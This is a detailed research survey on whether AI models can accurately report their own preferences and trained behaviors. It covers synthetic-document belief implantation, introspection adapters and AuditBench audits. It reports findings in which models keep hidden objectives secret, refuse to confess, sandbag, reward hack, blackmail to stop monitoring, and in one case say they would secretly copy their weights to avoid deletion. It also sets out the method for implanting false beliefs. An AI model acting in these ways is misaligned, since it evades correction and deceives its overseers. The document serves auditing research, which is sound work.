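In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the hidden-weights experiment on five open Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. All five eventually learned the characters' choices about equally well, with correlations of around 0.9 between the hidden weights and the weights behind the models' choices. Only the largest model began to report the hidden weights with any accuracy.

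Before training, every model except the smallest reported its preferences more accurately than chance, probably because common sense guided both its choices and its reports. Training replaced the commonsense preferences with random ones, and the reports no longer matched the choices. In the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, the correlation between the two even became negative. The researchers offer only a speculative explanation. If a small model describes its ordinary preferences accurately, an examiner can conclude little from that about how well it could report an unusual one.

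Training time mattered as much as model size. In a version of the largest model with slightly adjusted training settings, the choices after 1,000 training steps already correlated with the hidden weights at 0.82, but the model's reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. By step 3,000, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although none of the training examples in between had taught the model to report anything. Someone calibrating the check on this model would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it can describe its preferences, depending on which step they used.

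Atkinson and colleagues traced the difference to where the network stores the preferences, which was five or six layers earlier in the later version. They suspect that a model can describe a preference only if it is available early enough for the layers that produce the description to use it. To test this, they trained a 14-billion-weight model that had failed to report its preferences, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate. Training only the later layers had no such effect, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer weights.

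They also measured how much a model relies on the same parts of its adapter for choosing and for reporting. The average similarity was 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't. This supports the idea that accurate reports share a cause with the behavior they describe, rather than being right by luck. The two groups overlap too much to judge a single model by this measure.

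This pattern did not hold in every test. With Gemma-4, the researchers again found highly accurate reports only in the larger of two models (31 billion weights), but without the delay. When they let the Qwen model reason in writing before it answered, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, although they ran that test only once. Smaller models can also report some traits accurately. Bozoukov and colleagues got perfect scores on risk from a model with 9 billion weights, which only had to report one broad tendency with a familiar name, a much easier task than reporting 500 random numbers.

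### From trained behavior to ordinary behavior

A method that works on every trained copy may still fail on the behavior a model already had. *The Quine Test* (2026) compared the two cases by having models describe themselves and checking whether other models made more similar choices after reading the descriptions. When a model's preferences came from an explicit policy text, its self-description moved readers toward its choices by 0.185, almost as much as the policy text itself (0.198). Descriptions of the models' native preferences produced no gain on the same questions.

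A policy spelled out in words is about the easiest thing for a model to report, so the contrast should be smaller for behavior trained in by example. Its direction is still a concern, because the 70% success rate from the 20 copies applies to a strong habit that the examiner recently trained in. The invented model gives way in only 30% of cases, and its habit came from ordinary training.

The examiner can narrow the difference by training the copies to give way at various rates, perhaps 10%, 30% and 50%, and asking each how often it gives way. If the stated rates rise with the measured ones, the invented model's stated 5% should have been informative, and the examiner needs to explain why it was false. If every copy says 5% regardless of its training, the answer is a fixed phrase and would have been the same whether or not the model had given way those 30 times.

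## Does an implanted belief leave a mismatch?

In the calibration experiments, researchers trained a model to behave a certain way and then checked whether its self-reports changed to match. Someone who implants a self-belief instead trains the model to state the belief, and the check can detect it only if the model's behavior doesn't change to match.

Much of the evidence on implanted beliefs comes from *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true.

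### How document training works

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach Llama-3.3-70B false facts, such as that professionals bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They worked in four steps.

1. *Describe a world where the claim is true.* The description runs to several paragraphs and includes background, supporting reasons and consequences.
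2. *Generate documents.* A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then thinks of ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. The researchers used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
3. *Dilute them.* Each document gets a short tag at the start, which the model sees but does not learn to produce, and the researchers mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model brings up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.
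4. *Train.* A LoRA adapter learns to predict the text of the mixture, as in pretraining. The documents contain no examples of the model answering a user.

Writing the documents for one fact cost about $80. The belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though the least plausible facts needed more. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the original description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it applied the fact much less in related tasks. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made no clear difference.

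### Belief depth

A model that has memorized a sentence about cakes may still write a recipe for a 350°F oven. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured *belief depth*, the extent to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They used three measures:

- *Generality* is whether the model uses the fact in tasks only indirectly related to it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
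- *Robustness* is whether the model keeps the belief when it examines its own answer or when someone argues against it.
- *Internal representation* is whether the network's activity for the implanted statement resembles its activity for true statements. The researchers tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones.

They implanted 24 false facts from four classes, one at a time. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its original training data ends.

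| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

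For comparison, the researchers tried prompting and direct editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions a model reads before the conversation) for each fact, and the researchers kept the most convincing one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights that link one concept to another.

Direct editing did poorly throughout, often implanting a single consequence of a fact without the rest. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks but tended to abandon it when challenged. Document training did well on generality and robustness, except with some of the egregious facts.

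The probes gave a less clear result. An ordinary truth probe classified most facts implanted by prompting or documents as true. The researchers then built a stricter probe by implanting 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller model and searching for any direction in its activity that separated the two. This probe caught most of the false facts. The ones it missed were the most plausible ones implanted through documents, including all those dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it. Catching a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, since the probe may have picked up on quirks of the synthetic documents, such as their frequent use of words for surprise.

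### Telling a model to doubt itself

The robustness tests matter most for a model that examines its own beliefs. In one, Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief in the false fact only slightly in models trained on documents, but substantially in prompted models. In another test, Claude spent four turns pointing out contradictions that the false fact created. The document-trained models mostly kept their beliefs and often tried to persuade Claude that the fact was true.

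Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken implanted beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers. They lengthened its reasoning in four ways, for example by asking for up to 30 steps or by telling it to think for between five seconds and a full working day. They stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model had begun to repeat itself. The model changed sides partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one example, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but it still chose 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models little practice at questioning firmly held beliefs, which future training could change.

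A model first trained on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about document training adopted the false facts as strongly as a model without that training. When every document carried a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, only the egregious beliefs were weaker.

The models could sometimes name the implanted fact when told they had recently learned something false. But they named it about as often when told they had recently learned something true, so they were probably naming whatever they could recall most easily. The tag and the ordinary web pages removed most of this ability. A model therefore needs evidence from outside its own reflection to tell whether someone has given it a false belief.

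A model that is only pretending to believe a claim might pass these tests. Slocum and colleagues found that a model told to pretend a fact was true did much worse once they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. But in a separate experiment, Llama-3.3-70B was told to pretend that honey spoils quickly, which is false. It scored 100% on four measures of belief and stayed at or near 100% under similar warnings. The difference may come from how the models were told to pretend. Either way, standing by a claim under questioning is weaker evidence of belief than acting on it without being asked about it.

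Even a belief implanted by training on documents can be inconsistent. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could also identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that asserted it.

### From facts about the world to facts about the model

All 24 facts are about the world, not the model, and Slocum and colleagues note that beliefs about values may work differently. Researchers have also used documents to implant beliefs about a model's own situation and about how AI systems behave, which *Social Priors* (2026) lists separately from facts about the world.

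A false belief about cakes stays false however deeply it is implanted in a model, but training a model to believe that it keeps correct answers might make it keep them. If such a self-belief is deep enough, the model's behavior can come to match it, leaving no mismatch to detect. Shallow implants are therefore easier to catch with this check than deep ones.

Suppose the invented model originally gave way in 30% of cases, and its stated rate matched. Someone then trains it on documents that describe it as giving way in only 5%. If the training implants this belief, there are three possible outcomes.

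| What the training changes | Stated rate | Measured rate | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 5% | 30% | Mismatch |
| Speech and behavior | 5% | 5% | Match |
| Speech, and behavior in some contexts | 5% | 5% in some contexts, 30% in others | Depends on which contexts the record includes |

### When only speech changes

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether training on text about AI systems changes how a model answers questions about what an AI should do. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of its training text, in which AIs behave well in high-stakes situations. The models then answered 4,174 multiple-choice questions, each offering an aligned action (one the developers intend) and a misaligned one, such as making a successor model loyal to the AI's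 own goals.

The extra text reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions drawn from the same articles as the documents, and from 40% to 6% on questions from a textbook, for which the researchers had written no documents. The difference persisted after ordinary post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the standard model.

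These answers are closer to stated values than to a record of behavior, since the model only picks a letter. Tice and colleagues say the questions measure how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) also covers behavior. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, the researchers gave one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs. A second copy got 230,000 documents about misbehaving AIs, and a third got neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

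On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment. The copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on five of seven tests of chat behavior. On the other two, the copy trained on good examples did better in a blackmail scenario, while the copy trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

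The documents changed the models' answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but did not clearly change their behavior. They did not clearly change the models' self-reports in chat either, since one of the five chat tests with similar scores asked 150 questions about matters such as the model's own goals and preferences. An examiner who treated the multiple-choice answers as stated values would find a mismatch, while one who asked the models directly about their goals might not. OpenAI adds that there may have been too little training text, and that the experiment did not control for models recognizing that they were being tested.

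Training on text about the model itself has produced a clearer mismatch between what models say and what they do. In *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on text containing claims of consciousness. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down, a dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a desire for lasting memory and more autonomy, none of which appeared explicitly in the training text. Yet they remained cooperative on practical tasks. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models.

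Cooperation doesn't contradict these statements, though, because someone can dislike being monitored and still do the work. The check would find a mismatch only if the model made a more specific claim, such as that it would switch off the monitoring if it could, and then left it on when given the chance.

The training method also affects how closely a model's behavior matches what it says. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on 300 question-and-answer pairs in the voice of each of 15 characters, most of them historical figures such as Darwin. When the prompt named the character, the model answered questions about who it was as that character 98.4% of the time. The researchers then had it assert something the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether, and challenged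 it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It stood by the claim only 14.2% of the time, and used such claims in its reasoning on related questions 34.5% of the time.

A more thorough method raised these figures to 62.3% and 70.1%. It trained the model first to match a written account of the character's worldview, and then on the character's descriptions of itself. These results concern outdated beliefs about the world, held in a role, so they are only indirect evidence about self-beliefs. But they suggest that training on a few hundred sample answers can change who a model says it is while leaving much of its behavior unchanged, and that more thorough training can change both.

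### When behavior follows

In the best example of behavior following an implanted self-belief, the "incapable" models that Wu and colleagues trained responded "I don't know" to questions they could answer.

The researchers also presented the same training sentences as the thoughts of someone named Sam and as examples on a therapy worksheet. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the sentences as its own replies, its answers to untrained kinds of question shifted toward the belief by 22.0 percentage points. The shift was 16.5 points with Sam's thoughts and 11.2 points with the worksheet examples. Training text can therefore change how a model describes itself even when the text isn't about the model, although the effect is weaker.

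The belief spread in the other direction too. Whichever way the researchers presented the sentences, the model's judgments about itself, Sam and Jordan, who never appeared in training, changed by similar amounts. This could be a problem for the generic-subject control, because if an implanted belief also changes what a model says about AI assistants in general, its self-report will look like a stock answer. Wu and colleagues asked only about people, so whether such beliefs spread to AI assistants in general remains untested.

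A belief usually implies several claims, and training can make some of them true without affecting others. So even when a model's behavior has changed to match an implanted belief, an examiner may still detect the belief by testing a different claim. For the incapable models, "I often decline to answer" would be true, but "I would get these questions wrong if I had to answer" would be false. A belief about ability is easier to detect this way than one about a habit, because a model can easily decline a question, but believing it can't answer doesn't remove its ability to. The claim about pushback concerns only a habit, so if the model really does stand firm everywhere, the check will find no mismatch.

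### When behavior follows in some contexts

One experiment came close to implanting a false self-belief through documents. Researchers trained Qwen3-32B on text stating that Qwen3 holds a particular false belief, for example that the enzyme carbonic anhydrase uses magnesium (it uses zinc). They then asked eight questions about what Qwen3 believes and eight about the enzyme itself, four times each, under five system prompts.

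The model reported under every prompt that Qwen3 makes this mistake, but how often it made the mistake itself depended on the prompt. It did so more often when the prompt identified it as Qwen3 than when the prompt called it Claude or gave it no identity, and most often when the prompt told it to play the role of Qwen. Its behavior therefore only partly matched its statements. The researchers caution that the model may treat "You are Qwen" as an instruction to act like the Qwen in the documents. The model adopted false beliefs much less often when they could hurt someone, such as a false claim about when a toxic compound can form.

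The identity given in the prompt also affected a habit. After training on documents that described Qwen as refusing harmless questions about China, the model refused more of these questions when the prompt identified it as Qwen. An examiner who asks for a self-report under one identity and records the model's behavior under another could mistake the effect of the prompt for a false belief. The examiner should use the prompt that ordinary users get for both.

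Another experiment implanted a belief about the moral status of AI in Qwen3-32B. It used 6,903 documents about an invented 2027 report, which concluded that certain long-running AI agents are moral persons. The model scored highly on the measures of belief depth. On 50 questions about an AI that had stolen bitcoin from its user, the share of answers that sided with the AI rose from almost zero to 38%.

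A second AI then put the model through longer simulated situations. In an interview about AI welfare, the model called itself a moral person, though the invented report had given that status to only 11 other systems. It also said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion. But in five workplace scenarios, it behaved much like the original model. In one, it could have interfered with its own shutdown, and in another, made an unauthorized payment to an AI that complained of unpaid work.

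The model's interview answers and workplace behavior contradict each other less than they appear to. The model had also said that disabling a shutdown would be illegitimate, so leaving the shutdown alone was consistent with its stated view. None of the five scenarios was designed to test whether it would copy its own weights. Each scenario was also run only about five times, and five runs without an action are compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. A likely reason for the limited effect is that the belief needed a cue. In ordinary conversation, the model rarely mentioned the report without a cue such as the year 2027 or the term "long-horizon".

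A belief can also affect behavior in a seemingly unrelated context. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as ending a program before its tests can run. The model adopted the view and defended it in debate. Its behavior barely changed in most tests of misalignment, but in one scenario, where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, its score for misaligned reasoning or emails rose from about 0 to about 0.9. The researchers aren't sure why, and they note that critics consider this type of scenario unrealistic.

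They then trained the model to reward hack. This training can cause emergent misalignment, which the researchers hoped to prevent by having the model see hacking as acceptable. Instead, the model's average misalignment score, excluding the blackmail scenario, rose from 0.298 to 0.432, while the same training raised the score of a model without the documents from 0.265 to 0.298. Other documents linked reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences. The model did not already have this association, and it carried over as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one. An examiner therefore has to repeat the check after any further training, even if the model still states the same belief.

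In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about fictional characters who each had two unrelated traits. One character, for example, was fascinated by quantum mechanics and wanted to conquer humanity. The second trait was hidden at first, appearing in 0% of answers after this training. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to show only the first trait, and the second appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. In one of the models, a prompt asking for the first trait was enough to bring out the second in 45% to 56% of answers. Fine-tuning on a similar interest, such as chemistry, brought out the second trait in at most 10% of answers.

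Before the later fine-tuning, an examiner would have found nothing in these models' self-reports or records. Afterward, the new traits showed up mostly in what the models said about their tastes and goals, so it is unclear whether the models would also have acted on these traits.

For the claim about pushback, the chance of catching a belief that works only in some contexts depends on how the examiner mixes the trials. Suppose the implanted belief makes the invented model stand firm when the system prompt names it, so that it gives way in 5% of those cases, but it still gives way in 30% of the rest. If 90% of the 400 trials name the model, the expected number of surrenders is

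400 × (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.30) = 30

The threshold is 31, so the check would miss the false belief about half the time. With an even split, the expected number would be 70, and the check would almost certainly catch it.

The examiner can also report each context separately. In the 40 trials without the name, the model would give way about 12 times, compared with the 2 expected from its claim. This works only if the examiner varies the right thing. The experiments suggest starting with the name in the system prompt, the harm that acting on the belief would do, and any cues from the text that may have implanted it. The examiner could also vary whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. In the Qwen3 experiment, the model began giving the false answers within 500 training steps when it answered directly, but took more than 3,000 steps to reach the same level when it reasoned first.

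## Training models to report what they learned

Plain questions fail with models trained not to confess, like those in AuditBench, and with many triggered behaviors, which models leave out of their self-reports. In these cases, the examiner can train the model to answer better. Researchers have developed three methods, which differ mainly in whether they require permission to fine-tune the model, a large collection of model organisms, or the model's own training data.

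### Learning to admit mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit wrong answers, using a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They wrote two conversations for each of 385 high-school questions, one with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer, for a total of 770. In each conversation, the assistant answers the question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The model trained on the wrong answers as well as the admissions, so it learned to make occasional mistakes that it could then admit. None of the conversations mentioned a hidden goal.

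The researchers then gave the model four long tasks. In each, the system prompt included a second objective and an instruction to keep it secret. One task was to book travel for visitors to a conference, and the secret objective was to use only American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. In control runs, the model had no second objective. After each run, an interrogator asked the model a multiple-choice question about whether it had a hidden objective.

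The researchers scored the answers using F1, which combines precision P (the share of admissions that are true) with recall R (the share of hidden objectives the model admits):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The trained model scored 0.98 on average. The untrained model scored 0 because it always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model made false admissions in at most 1% of control runs, but even that rate could be a problem if hidden objectives are rare. If 1 in 100 agents had one, 10,000 agents would make at most 100 true admissions and up to 99 false ones.

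The interrogator also asked what the objective was. Li and colleagues divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. The trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the untrained model revealed none. Giving the trained model an innocent cover story made no difference on three of the four tasks. The model denied more when the interrogator opened with a free-form question instead of a multiple-choice one.

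These objectives were in the system prompt, so the model could still read them during the interrogation. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a model more willing to disclose what it knows, but it does not show that training can give a model knowledge of its own habits. The model also reported the objective in its prompt whether or not it had carried it out, and it completed the secret objective in 45% to 100% of runs.

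Training a model to be more honest helps even less when the model has a false belief about itself. A model that believes it keeps correct answers isn't lying when it says so, so it would probably say the same thing after the training.

### One adapter for many models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, worked on behaviors that fine-tuning had put into the weights. They built on *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025), which had trained an adapter to make fine-tuned models describe how they had changed. According to Shenoy and colleagues, that method did not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of behavior. Theirs has four steps:

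1. *Make model organisms.* The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behavior, such as playing down fire risks or introducing errors when asked to fix spelling.
2. *Write the correct reports.* For each copy, they paired general questions, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics, with first-person descriptions of its behavior.
3. *Train one adapter on all the copies.* They attached the same LoRA adapter to each copy in turn and adjusted it until the copies described their own behaviors.
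4. *Attach it to a new model.* The adapter works only on models fine-tuned from the same original.

The third step minimizes the loss

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)]

Here M is the original model, Δᵢ is the change that gives copy *i* its behavior, and A is the introspection adapter, the only part that training alters. The question is x, the correct description is y, and E is an average over copies and questions. The loss is low when every copy assigns high probability to its own correct description. Since the question may be the same for every copy, the answer has to depend on Δᵢ for the loss to be low.

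The researchers then had the adapter produce reports for copies it had not been trained on. An AI judge scored these reports, and further training taught the adapter to produce accurate reports rather than invented ones.

The model already seems to contain much of the information it needs to report what it learned. In a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, adding one fixed vector at a single layer made correct reports 2.38 times as common. This fits the earlier experiments in which a single steering vector was enough to produce both a behavior and a report of it. Larger models benefited more from an adapter. On new behaviors of familiar kinds, the share of correct reports with the adapter rose from 37.7% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% in one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size.

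An adapter can also reduce its loss by memorizing the training copies. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained an adapter for Qwen3-14B on 520 copies. After 300 steps, it had been trained on each copy about 18 times, and its reports on AuditBench models did not improve after that. They created extra training models by averaging the weights of two copies and writing a description that covered both behaviors. This raised the share of correct reports by 4.7 percentage points, to about 20%. The gain ranged from 0.4 to 7.3 points, depending on how the AuditBench models had been trained.

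### How well the adapter does on AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each of AuditBench's 14 behaviors in four ways, combining two kinds of training data with two methods of stopping the models from confessing. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behavior. To prevent confessions, they then either trained the models only on discreet answers or also penalized confessions. In tests on 50 scenarios per model, every model showed its behavior more strongly than the original model did.

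In the main test, an AI investigator chats with a model, uses one other tool, and submits ten guesses about the hidden behavior. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. Shenoy and colleagues report a success rate of 59% with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. In a revised version of AuditBench, however, one tool reached 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be very small. With that tool, another AI writes the openings of texts, and the model continues them outside the usual chat format. Chatting alone succeeded in 35.5% of audits.

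Sheshadri and colleagues found that the success of auditing tools depended heavily on how a behavior was implanted. Text continuation succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, perhaps because it resembles their training. None of the tools they tested beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on models that were trained on conversations and penalized for confessing.

Shenoy and colleagues also found that the adapter produced at least one correct report for 50 of the 56 models. However, an examiner who doesn't know the answer still has to work out which report is correct.

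The adapter failed in a more revealing way on a model organism called the reward-model sycophant. Researchers had trained this model to exploit 52 supposed biases in a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Over 100 questions, the sycophant admitted to 16 of these behaviors with the adapter and 2 without it. It never said that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model, which was the aim behind all 52 behaviors. Stated values are supposed to reveal such an aim, while an examiner could have found the individual habits in a record of the model's past behavior.

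The adapter is also less sensitive to behaviors that the original model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviors. When fine-tuning added the behavior after they had trained the adapter, 22% and 26% of reports mentioned it, compared with 8% and 10% when the model they built the adapter on already had it. The invented model's habit of giving way came from ordinary training, so an adapter built on that model might well miss it.

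Trainers implanted all these behaviors on purpose. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, looked for unintended side effects. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models and measured how readily each complied with harmful requests compared with its original model. They then trained adapters to report the change in each category of harm, so the correct answers came from measured behavior instead of a trainer's intentions.

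For new Qwen models and familiar categories, the best adapter correctly reported "safer", "riskier" or "unchanged" 72.6% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always giving the most common training answer. When the categories were also new, the adapter scored 56.3% against that baseline's 48.4% for Qwen, and 51.9% against 51.0% for Gemma. A classifier that used the models' internal activity was competitive with the adapters. Reports of unplanned changes are therefore still far less reliable than the AuditBench results might suggest.

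### An adapter for one model

An introspection adapter's success on a new model depends on whether that model resembles the copies the adapter was trained on. Kutsyk and Zieliński avoid this dependence by building a separate adapter for each model they audit. Their method, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), needs the model's weights and its fine-tuning data, but no collection of model organisms.

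The method first runs the model on up to 500 prompts from its fine-tuning data and the same number of neutral prompts, and records the model's internal activity just before it answers. The average difference in activity between the two sets gives a direction that represents the trained behavior. The method then trains an adapter to move the model's activity toward this direction while it answers general questions about itself. Too strong a push can make the model perform the behavior instead of describing it, for example by answering in French. A second part of the training counteracts this by keeping the activity close to what is typical of plain English descriptions.

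Kutsyk and Zieliński compared SAR with the published introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with an implanted behavior and one without. They asked each version 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of its five answers described the target behavior. For the version without an implant, the target was its tendency to give thorough answers. The average hit rate was 0.66 for SAR and 0.39 for the introspection adapter.

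Like the ten-run harm rates in the emergent misalignment experiments, a best-of-five hit rate overstates how good a typical answer is. If every answer had the same chance of being right, a chance of only 19% would produce a hit rate of 0.66.

The introspection adapter's results varied widely between models. Its hit rate was 1.00 for a model that inserts French phrases into its answers and 0.00 for one that switches entirely to French. When the researchers retrained the first model with different LoRA settings, the hit rate fell to 0.10. Memorization may also partly explain the perfect score, since that model's data was probably in the adapter's training set. SAR stayed above 0.10 for every model.

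SAR uses the fine-tuning data, so its reports might only summarize that data. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński built adapters for five stages in the training of the model that switches to French. SAR's hit rate was at most 0.08 at the two stages when the model had barely learned to switch, and more than 0.50 once it had mostly learned to. The data was the same at every stage, so the reports depended on what the model had learned.

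That is encouraging for finding trained behaviors, but less so for finding false self-beliefs. If someone trained the invented model on documents saying that it keeps correct answers, it might learn the claim rather than the behavior. SAR could then produce a fluent but false report that the model keeps correct answers.

| Method | What the examiner needs | Main weakness for this check |
|---|---|---|
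| Self-report fine-tuning | Permission to fine-tune the model, and 770 short conversations | Tested only on objectives the model could read in its prompt |
| Introspection adapter | The model's weights, and many model organisms made from the same original | Unreliable for models unlike its training copies |
| SAR | The model's weights and its fine-tuning data | Needs data that outsiders rarely have |

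### Invented reports

When these adapters fail, they usually don't produce an "I don't know". Across the eight Qwen models, 59% of answers with the introspection adapter described a distinctive behavior the model had not been trained to show, compared with 29% with SAR. These figures come from an AI judge. Human raters found a smaller gap, with the introspection adapter producing these false descriptions 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as SAR. For the two models where the introspection adapter found almost nothing, at least 99% of its answers were false descriptions of this kind.

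A report can describe a behavior correctly but invent its trigger. Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter might correctly report that a model switches to French but add that it does so "when the user greets me in Spanish". Shenoy and colleagues found a related problem in reports on nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of the models, at least one of the introspection adapter's reports revealed that the model failed to refuse harmful requests, but no report mentioned the cipher.

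The invented behaviors come partly from how the reporter was trained. Every copy used to train the introspection adapter had a behavior to report, so the adapter never learned when to report nothing. Shenoy and colleagues note that the adapter tends to attribute behaviors from its training set to other models, especially to the original model. SAR's sample training answers also presuppose that there is something to report, since they start with phrases such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual".

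These reports can be hard to interpret. When two models trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, were given an introspection adapter, 33.0% of their answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The higher rate is a useful warning, but the details were mostly wrong. They typically described answering questions on some subject incorrectly unless the user gave a password, which was the pattern in the adapter's training set.

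The mix of training examples also affects how accurate the reports are. When Shenoy and colleagues added models with benign roles to an adapter's training set, its rate of correct reports on AuditBench's misaligned behaviors fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many benign examples made the adapter less likely to report anything harmful.

The problem remains when a separate model does the reporting. *LoRAcles* trains language models to read the weights of a LoRA adapter and answer questions about them. It reports the best results so far on AuditBench and some success at naming triggers, but warns that its models are prone to hallucination and find only the most prominent changes.

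An invented report can mislead an examiner who is comparing a model's stated values with its behavior, because it is fluent, in the first person, and sounds like a confession. If the examiner treats the report as the model's stated value and finds that the behavioral record contradicts it, they could conclude that the model has a false belief about itself, when the adapter created the claim. The stated value therefore has to come from the model without the adapter, and the trained report is only a hypothesis about what the model does.

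False leads also waste investigators' time. In one AuditBench experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest. The altered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate was 22.3%, compared with 35.5% for plain chat.

A lead is much more useful when the investigator tests it. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally. Plain chat rarely revealed this. When a tool made the model write the *user's* side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favoritism. With this tool, the investigator identified the behavior in 14 of 16 audits.

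### Testing a report on behavior

Suppose the invented model is a fine-tuned version of an open model for which an introspection adapter exists. With the adapter attached, the examiner asks it 100 general questions, five times each. Two claims recur in the 500 answers. The model says in 60 answers that it gives in when the user is a teacher, and in 50 that it gets arithmetic wrong unless the user gives a password.

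The examiner first attaches the adapter to the original model and asks the same questions. The password claim appears 45 times in the original model's answers, and the teacher claim appears 5 times. The password claim is probably a common fabrication, so the examiner tests the teacher claim first.

The examiner then removes the adapter, because the claim is about what the model does without it, and runs the pushback trials in three versions. The user says nothing about their job, says they are a teacher, or names another job, such as nurse. The third version checks whether the adapter reported a real behavior but the wrong trigger. All three versions use the same objections and the same 200 questions, which the model first answers correctly.

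| What the user says | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a job | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| "I'm a teacher" | 96 of 200 (48%) |
| Names another job | 92 of 200 (46%) |

Kutsyk and Zieliński measure a triggered behavior by subtracting its average score without the trigger from its average score with it. The same calculation here gives

d = 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.18

If the trials are independent, the standard error of this difference is

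SE = √(0.48 × 0.52/200 + 0.30 × 0.70/200) ≈ 0.048

The 95% interval is therefore about 9 to 27 percentage points, so the model does give in more often to users who say they are teachers. But the difference between teachers and people with other jobs is only 2 points, with an interval from −8 to 12. The test supports the claim that the model gives in more often when users mention their job, which is different from the claim in the report.

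To find out whether fine-tuning caused this, the examiner runs the same three versions on the original model. If the original model's rates are similar, the habit probably predates fine-tuning, even though the adapter is supposed to describe what fine-tuning changed.

The examiner should also repeat a successful test with new questions, particularly after testing many reports. If ten reports are all false and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly supporting one, the chance that at least one passes is

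1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

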